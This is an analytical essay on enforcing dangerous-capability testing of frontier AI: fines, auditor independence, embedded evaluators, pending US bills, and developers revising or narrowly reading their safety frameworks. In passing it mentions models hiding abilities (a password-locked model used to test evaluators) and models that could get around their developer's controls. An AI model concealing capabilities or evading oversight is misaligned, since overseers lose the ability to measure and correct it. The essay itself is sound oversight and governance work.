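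Dahm and colleagues study this trade-off in more detail, with clinical trials as their main example. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from running trials, partly because of what the researchers call the confidence effect. When inspectors look for hidden problems and find none, the public becomes more optimistic about the product, so a firm that never ran a trial benefits from the inspectors' work. The largest possible fine may therefore not be the best one, contrary to Becker's model, and leaving some concealment unpunished can even be better.

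For capability triggers, regulators have reason to establish a duty to test before raising the fine for concealment. Polinsky and Shavell note that a state can enforce disclosure only if it has some chance of determining whether a firm has the information. A compulsory test makes that easier, because a developer can no longer excuse a missing result by saying it never ran the test.

### Applying the theory to AI

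Several papers from 2026 model audits of AI companies or systems, though mostly for related problems. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies a company that must delete personal data from a trained model and a regulator that decides how thoroughly to check. The regulator tries to maximise income from fines minus the cost of audits. That objective is risky for a capability regulator, because it would earn nothing if every developer behaved well. The paper also assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the model, for instance from a public registry, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to discover them.

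*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how a developer should release a system whose abilities help both attackers and defenders. It assumes the system has already cleared the threshold for deployment, so it doesn't address whether the developer reported its tests honestly. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem. Inspectors of capability tests nearly always have to work with noisy, partial evidence, so regulators can't yet use these results to decide how often to inspect.

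### Where fines stop working

A fine fails if the developer can treat it as a business expense. In the earlier case where the obligation costs 1,000, if the chance of discovery is one in four, the fine for missing a dangerous model would have to exceed 3,760. A legal maximum that looks severe for an ordinary model may therefore be trivial for a flagship model. American drug law has this weakness. Dahm and colleagues note that sponsors who fail to post trial results face fines of up to $10,000 a day, which critics consider too low. A year of fines at that rate comes to $3.65 million, less than half of what a weak test saves the developer in the running example.

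Small companies pose the opposite problem, because a regulator can't collect more than they own. A developer worth 100 can pay a fine of at most 100, so the chance of discovery has to be above 40% to deter it.

A fine won't deter a developer if the regulator learns of a capability only after a catastrophic attack, because by then the developer may owe its victims more than it has, and a further debt makes no difference. A regulator can avoid this problem by penalizing weak tests, since those penalties come earlier. It can also suspend a release until the developer repeats the test properly, which delays even a rich company.

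All of this assumes that inspectors can recognize a weak test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. If the auditor could spot only 40% of the faults, these chances would fall to 16% and 41%. Repeated audits are less useful for AI because a developer may have replaced the model long before the third audit.

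Mistakes in the other direction weaken deterrence as well. Suppose that inspectors wrongly condemn a share a of honest tests. The fine for a weak test then has to exceed

8/(d − a).

When inspectors catch one in four weak tests, the smallest fine that makes honest testing pay is 32 if they never condemn an honest test, and about 53 if they condemn one honest test in ten. If they condemn honest tests as often as weak ones, no fine is large enough, because testing honestly no longer lowers the developer's chance of being fined.

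Rival developers may be better than a government inspector at recognising a weak test, and they have a motive to look. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies firms that test each other's products in the hope of getting a violator blocked from sale. It finds that relying on rivals works in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality, which sounds a lot like frontier AI, and that a regulator's own tests can discourage rivals from testing. But a rival can usually examine only the released model, with its refusals and filters in place. Checking whether the developer's test was weak requires access to the version the developer tested and to the records of that test.

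## Who runs the tests and audits the results

Developers mostly decide who may examine the model versions they tested and the records of those tests. More access would help, but an experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that when a company picks and pays its own auditors, they will often write false reports.

### Six levels of outside scrutiny

The table runs from the weakest arrangement to the strongest.

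| Arrangement | Access it needs | Avoidance it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and publishes a report | The public report | Missing tests, late reports, a pass mark that moves between reports | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Outsiders review the report | The full report, the underlying results and answers from staff | Conclusions that don't follow from the scores | Abilities that the developer's tests failed to draw out |
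| Outsiders test before release | A version that rarely refuses, a large token budget and enough time | Weak elicitation, untested capabilities | Earlier internal use, later upgrades |
| Auditors check compliance | Test plans, logs, dates and records of decisions | Skipped or late tests, unreported runs | A rule that asks too little |
| Embedded evaluators work inside the company | Continuing access to staff, systems and unreleased models | Selective reruns, internal use, upgrades between tests | Whatever the developer puts off limits |
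| Government tests | Legal power to demand the model and the records | All of the above, even if the developer won't cooperate | Whatever the agency lacks the time or skill to find |

Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each problem in a biology test, although it committed to ten in its test plan. A reader of the system card may see only "below threshold". A reviewer with the full results can see that the model had one attempt, and an outside tester can allow ten and get a higher score. An auditor who has the plan can report that the developer broke it. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with ongoing access like an employee's, might discover that staff also ran the ten-attempt version and dropped it when the score looked bad. A government agency with the power to delay the release could do so until the developer repeats the test.

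The ranking is rough. An agency that gets a finished model for a month may learn less about the developer's testing than an embedded evaluator who was present during it. A yearly compliance audit may find a skipped test after the developer has already replaced the model.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of them hire and pay a private firm to do it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years to see whether a different arrangement would make these auditors more honest. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

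- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by the repeat visits.

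Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, that rate was 23 percentage points lower, at roughly 6%. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Better recruits don't explain the improvement, because auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one.

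The old system had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI, but licensing auditors wasn't enough while plants could shop around. The regulator renewed licences every two years and could withdraw them for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

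Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors. Two differences seem especially important for AI.

There are far fewer audits to re-check in AI. An auditor who files ten false reports a year, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting caught at least once, while an evaluator who writes one false report on an AI developer has only a 20% chance. A regulator with a handful of developers to watch should therefore re-check most assessments, which is probably feasible.

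The other difference is that a second team may repeat the first team's mistakes. Two honest teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two teams that are poor at eliciting a model's abilities can agree on a score that is far too low. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical remedy by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They treated repeat visits as a good substitute, since pollution varies on its own. Rahman's idea looks practical for AI. A regulator could give evaluators a password-locked model with a known hidden ability, mixed in with their ordinary work, and base part of their pay on whether they find it.

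### What binds developers now

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in Illinois, which had enacted SB 315 by August 2026.

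None of the three requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules. If a law only requires a developer to follow its own framework, an auditor can establish at most that the developer kept its promises, however weak they were.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for these models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to have independent outsiders test their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator but can't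 find one. METR has written an example framework based mainly on this chapter, but warns that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Employees can reveal avoidance that no outsider would think to look for, such as an abandoned test run or a manager who pressured a team. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a major danger or a violation of the law. An engineer in another department who sees the same thing may not be protected.

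Federal arrangements are still voluntary. A June 2026 executive order requires agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators.

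### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. The six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

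Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

In the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. An embedded team could have spoken to the staff directly, including those who had given reassuring answers. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

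Compared with Gujarat, this arrangement gives the evaluator more access but less independence. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a research group that studies frontier models has reason to value access even if it isn't paid, and it could lose that access by writing a harsh report. METR's published criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey is some reassurance that it would write one anyway. A fixed term that the developer can't cut short would be a better safeguard.

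Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavourable review of the capability that the novice threshold covers. However, it let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and says it will consider giving the group more freedom.

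### Federal proposals against the Gujarat findings

Three proposals from October and November 2026 would require outside scrutiny. One is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress and that Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Another is the five-principle outline in Amodei's November post. The third, an unsigned proposal titled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would rely on federal examiners.

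| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's principles | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't pick its auditor | Doubtful: the Commerce Department registers evaluators, and developers would apparently choose among them | Met if a government agency tests; unclear if a licensed private body does | Met: the examiners are federal |
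| Pay doesn't reward a clean report | Partly met: developers could reportedly pay, but not according to the findings | Unclear | Probably met, though the source of funding is unclear |
| Someone repeats a random share of the work | Not in Baker Botts' summary | Not in Mathur's account | Not included |

Under Anthropic's draft, registered evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The restriction on pay would rule out bonuses for favorable results. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator could still hire a more agreeable one the next year, as plants in Gujarat could with their auditors. Congress could prevent this by having the department assign evaluators and collect their fees from developers.

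The draft also limits how the government can act on an honest finding. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if a federal judge agreed. An evaluator who showed that a developer's bioweapons test was weak wouldn't necessarily have shown a risk that meets this standard. In Gujarat, plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more truthful audits. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could weaken scrutiny in some states.

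Amodei's principles go further and would require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, and they could not train or deploy a model past set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

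The waiting period would help outside testers, who often get too little time, and would make it harder for a developer to rely on a model before anyone has checked it. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period itself. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under that rule, a developer couldn't use a lenient evaluator's approval as a complete defence in court.

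*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to making examiners independent of the companies they examine. National laboratories and agencies responsible for security, health and standards would publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Developers would no longer write their own thresholds, a change the Gujarat reform didn't need because the state already set pollution limits. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers with full access to their models and facilities. However, the proposal's section on liability for concealing serious risks covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

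*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in Congress in July, reports that the bill would require large developers to have an annual independent audit. The very largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. If "retain" means that the developer picks and pays the organisation, this arrangement would be close to Gujarat's old one. However, the bill would also require published frameworks to meet federal minimum requirements, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so auditors would have more to check than the developer's own promises.

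The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would send models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would therefore benefit if the agency were understaffed, and they would have a reason to hand over information slowly unless the review period paused while the agency waited for it.

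Any of these could change a lot before it becomes law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours sees signs of that much support for protecting whistleblowers, but expects that it would be hard to get for stronger rules.

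### Secrecy, capture and scarce expertise

Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The worry is reasonable, because details of how a company trains a model may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the model's risks. But it is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they can see. Evaluators can give a regulator the full report and publish a redacted one, and a right to dispute redactions makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

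Government reviews can be secret too. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies know the details of the administration's voluntary review process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model passed a demanding review or an easy one. An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish which capabilities it tests for, how long it had to test, and what happens if a model fails.

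Capture, where evaluators come to share the interests of the company they watch, is harder to prevent. Evaluators who spend years in a developer's office make friends there and may want jobs there. One writer credited on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one credited adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how easily people change employers in a small field, though not that either person was biased. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Their own results are more hopeful, since changing the incentives made the same auditors much more truthful. It would help to rotate evaluators, have them wait before joining a company they assessed, and have people from elsewhere re-check their work.

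Government officials can also have a conflict of interest, because they may hope for industry jobs. ARI (2026) still prefers to start with government examiners and bring in private ones only once the market for private examiners can resist capture. This seems sensible if the alternative is letting developers choose from a few firms that need their business.

The most serious practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Jacob Krell, a security practitioner, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that neither the audit methods nor a body of certified assessors exists yet. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the American AI Security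 Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Finding qualified examiners is probably a bigger obstacle than funding them. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives $5 billion in revenue as one of the thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. If five companies each paid 0.1% of that amount into a common pool every year, they would raise $25 million annually, enough for 100 examiners at $250,000 each (the rate and the salary are invented). Finding 100 people who can elicit a frontier model's full abilities would be much harder, because developers compete for the same people and can pay them more.

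A small workforce also makes it hard to assign testers at random, because only two or three groups may be able to test models for biological weapons capabilities. A regulator could still choose at random which group assesses a developer and which repeats some of the tests. Six people can't read everything inside Anthropic, but they can choose what to read without telling the company in advance. If a developer can't predict which runs auditors will examine, it has to keep all of its records in order.

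## Changing thresholds and obligations without creating a way out

Developers write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, so they will get some of them wrong. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a living document. But a developer that can correct a threshold can also raise it when a model gets close, avoiding the obligation without weakening or delaying any tests. To tell correction from avoidance, outsiders can compare the old wording with the new, and check what reason the developer gave and how close a model was to the threshold at the time.

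### Two rewrites

The table draws on OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), Fortune (2025) for OpenAI's old release limit, and GovAI's comparison of Anthropic's policies.

| Change | Old text | New text | Stated reason | How near a model was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion | A risk covered by the framework | Left to usage rules and investigations of misuse | A sharper focus on risks that meet five criteria | The announcement gives no test result |
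| OpenAI, April 2025: release limit | No release above "medium risk" | A High model may go out with sufficient safeguards | Stronger models will need safeguards that work | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High three months later |
| OpenAI, April 2025: rivals | No such clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Shifts in the frontier landscape | Unclear |
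| Anthropic, February 2026: pause | No training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Removed; many stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | A company that slows down alone falls behind less responsible ones | Leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years |
| Anthropic, February 2026: AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that can "fully automate" an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | GovAI reports no separate reason | Anthropic could barely rule out the lower threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 |

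The change to the research thresholds looks most like avoidance, because Anthropic made it in the same month that it struggled to rule out the lower threshold for Opus 4.6. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy drops both the lower threshold and this requirement. It keeps only the higher threshold, as Anthropic had previously defined it.

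There is also an innocent explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the lower threshold meant, and a threshold that nobody can measure is a poor basis for a decision. Anthropic had also promised to publish the kind of report that crossing the threshold would have required for Opus 4.6, so it avoided little for that model. But it dropped the duty for later models and didn't determine that it had met the remaining threshold until November.

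Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for this. The new version came out on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company later withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic therefore stopped listing cyber operations just as the danger became serious, though it didn't escape an existing obligation, because they had only been a capability under "active assessment" and never a formal category.

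OpenAI's release limit may have changed less than it appears. The old limit was stricter only if OpenAI rated its models without counting their safeguards. The removal of persuasion is a clearer loosening. OpenAI now restricts the use of its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, but these rules don't depend on how persuasive a model is, so no test result can trigger stronger measures. OpenAI also didn't say in its announcement which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. In May 2026, it listed a related risk, "harmful manipulation", in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets legal requirements.

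### The clauses about rivals

According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company's announcement is more guarded and sets four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

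These conditions would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The added risk might be small, since attackers could already use the rival's model, but a third company with a similar clause could then point to two weakly protected competitors to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

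Anthropic broadened its clause about rivals in stages. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival be on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic reversed its approach. GovAI explains that the company used to start with strong future safeguards and allowed itself to weaken them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

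### Narrow readings of the same words

A developer can also narrow an obligation without changing its text. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods.

The dispute comes from the framework's layout, in which OpenAI describes each threshold's risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risk column, in a passage about models that could get around the company's own controls. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy.

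The Midas Project's reading is the plainer one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the April 2025 text, also treats cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though, because a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk described beside it.

An earlier edit made the narrow reading more powerful. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as a separate risk. It then split this category and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics, for which it promises to develop tests but sets no thresholds. Ten months later, it treated long-range autonomy as a condition for safeguards while saying it had no robust way to test for that ability. OpenAI may not have planned this, but it shows why reviewers should check how an edit to one clause affects the others.

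Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, around the time it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. Staff had disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees with access to the weights. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that protecting against these employees was unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The same security could therefore pass or fail depending on how people read the standard. Excluding the attackers who are hardest to stop may have been sensible, but making that choice just before a launch can determine whether a company has kept its promise.

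### OpenAI's unfinished revision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. On 18 August, it said it would change its framework again. Constantin and other journalists called this a rewrite. OpenAI itself wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current text.

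The timing was suspicious, but the measures OpenAI announced that day all made its practices stricter. Two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing threshold, so it doesn't seem to have used the revision to avoid that classification. In November OpenAI described new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before each stage of development. It doesn't seem to have published a successor to the April 2025 framework, so outsiders can't yet tell which thresholds it will keep.

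This episode also shows the danger of leaving an obligation undefined. In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, but left the specification for later. It then had to decide what was adequate with Astra already under development. Anthropic's old policy had the same weakness. GovAI notes that the company never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. A developer that waits to define its obligations can decide how demanding they are after it knows which model must meet them.

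### Lighter consequences and broken promises

Karnofsky argues that severe consequences corrupt a company's judgement, and he felt this had begun to happen at Anthropic. The new policy therefore separates the description of risk from the response to it. A risk report describes how dangerous the models are, but a bad conclusion does not automatically trigger a halt. A roadmap sets safety goals, and if the company misses one, he expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

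He thinks these penalties can still get safeguards built, because the old policy's influence came mostly from public goals that leaders supported. People inside Anthropic have debated whether the roadmap will be as effective without the threat of delay, and he calls this an open question.

Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. One recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding more than a dozen times and asking to be held to it. The critic compares Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom the critic had quoted, replies that he was explaining the conditions for a pause, which the text made clear, and that whether Anthropic might change the text was a separate question. His account of the text is fair,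 but people who relied on the promise wanted to know what the company would do. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

The critics also worry about the effect on other companies. A developer that makes a strict promise can gain trust and recruits at once. If it can drop the promise before giving anything up to keep it, its competitors learn that strict promises require little sacrifice.

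Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first disliked the change. They then decided that openly revising the promise was better than leaving it in place and not following it, or invoking the escape clause and arguing that Anthropic's models added little risk. But they expect a report of unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They would have liked Anthropic to promise more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models.

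A calculation shows why both sides have a point. Take the earlier case where the obligation is an open-ended pause and the developer loses 1,000 by pausing. Suppose that rewriting the policy after a bad test result loses it R in trust. Rewriting also leaves the model unprotected, which adds the developer's own expected loss of 60. The developer will choose the smaller loss, either 1,000 from pausing or R + 60 from rewriting. The loss from not testing is still 12.

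| Cost of rewriting, R (invented figures, $ millions) | Cost of honest testing | What the developer does if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | Rewrites the policy and releases the model unprotected |
| 200 | 54 | Rewrites the policy and releases the model unprotected |
| 2,000 | 202 | Pauses |

When rewriting is free, an honest test costs only 2 more than no test, so there is little pressure on the result, as Karnofsky hopes. But the developer also leaves the model unprotected, as the critics fear. If rewriting is very expensive, the developer keeps to the pause, but it can then save 190 by not testing. A less expensive obligation is much easier to protect. If it costs 100, complying is cheaper than rewriting whenever R is above 40, and the developer saves only 10 by not testing.

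### Would anyone have paused?

The two sides disagree less about this than their tone suggests. Karnofsky doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading company stop for long on its own, and GovAI's authors already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would. The critic had long predicted that Anthropic would have to change its security commitments because no fast-moving company could meet them.

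Karnofsky concludes from this that companies should promise what they can do, and tell governments plainly that voluntary policies can't keep risk low. The critic thinks conditional promises wasted years of effort, and wants campaigners to press for direct limits on computing power, which don't require anyone to judge a model's capabilities. Hubinger partly agrees, because he had always expected the policies to work by becoming regulation, and he now thinks that is very unlikely.

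Later in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra while it was still unsure about a threshold, and Anthropic put off training a model for six weeks. These decisions complicate the shared premise because they make a promise to stop for weeks more believable than it looked in February. Neither shows that a company would stop for years while its rivals continued.

A second disagreement is about whether outsiders could make severe consequences workable. If someone who loses nothing from a pause decides whether a model has crossed the line, the losses no longer directly influence that decision. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it risky to commit to early. A reviewer who reached an unreasonable conclusion would have great credibility, and the company could hardly argue back without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees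 have friends in AI safety groups and could become major donors to those groups.

Companies have since begun to try it. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged. These first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and the published terms do not appear to let an assessor declare a threshold crossed or order a pause. Nobody has yet combined severe consequences for crossing a threshold with an independent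 judge of whether it has been crossed.

### Rules for revision

A good rule for revision should let a developer fix mistakes quickly but make it hard to escape an obligation that is about to apply. Advance notice is the simplest safeguard. A developer could publish the full text of any looser clause 90 days before it takes effect, and let stricter clauses apply at once. OpenAI (2025) wrote in February that it planned to refine its thresholds, 67 days before the new framework appeared, but it didn't give the new wording. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's change a year before it happened, and the company privately showed people previews.

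The drawback is that a bad rule stays in force during the notice period. Karnofsky says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work every day and wishes the change had come much faster. It can also be hard to tell whether a revision loosens the policy, because developers tend to combine changes. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause and added risk reports in the same document. Reviewers should judge each clause separately so that they don't accept a new report as a substitute for a missing safeguard.

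A stronger rule would forbid loosening while a model is near a threshold, meaning that it has set off an alert or the developer can't confidently rule out that it has crossed. This rule would have kept Anthropic's lower research threshold in place for Opus 4.6. Karnofsky's reasoning partly supports it, since he thinks a change at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal than an earlier one. But a leading developer nearly always has a model near some threshold, and flaws in a threshold often show up only when a model gets close.

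A developer could compromise by applying the new text only to models that begin training after its publication. Staff would then work under two sets of rules for a while. Karnofsky rejected a similar arrangement because teams need to know which safety work comes first. That objection is serious for safeguards, which involve much of the company, but weaker for thresholds, which only a few people apply.

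Outside approval of changes would deal with cases that fixed rules don't cover. Anthropic's board already approves changes to its policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on updates and approval, but a company's own bodies share its interest in avoiding costs. A regulator could instead have the power to veto changes that loosen a policy, while leaving developers free to make it stricter. The regulator might be slow or timid, and Karnofsky doubts that government agencies want to give public opinions on individual companies' risk practices.

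A more basic objection to any rule that makes revision harder, including the veto, is that developers who expect it will promise less at the start. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would treat later changes. The veto therefore works best if the law sets minimum thresholds and obligations, so that developers can't protect themselves by starting with an empty policy.

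Developers should also explain each change and compare the new text with both the first version and the previous one. Anthropic's clause about rivals went from covering a rare emergency to covering the normal case through a series of changes that each looked smaller than the overall shift. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Outsiders will find that hard to check, because a company that has failed to build a safeguard can usually argue that the safeguard was a poor use of its time. They can at least ask for evidence supporting that argument that predates the failure.

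If a disputed clause could reasonably require a safeguard, the developer should apply the safeguard by default until it has published a clarification and an outside body has accepted it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to settle the meaning of "in conjunction with" before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics could abuse the rule by finding a burdensome reading of every loosely worded sentence, and developers might respond with narrower promises. Limiting the rule to readings that an independent reviewer finds plausible would reduce the abuse. A short deadline for the reviewer would keep a dispute over one phrase from delaying a release for months.
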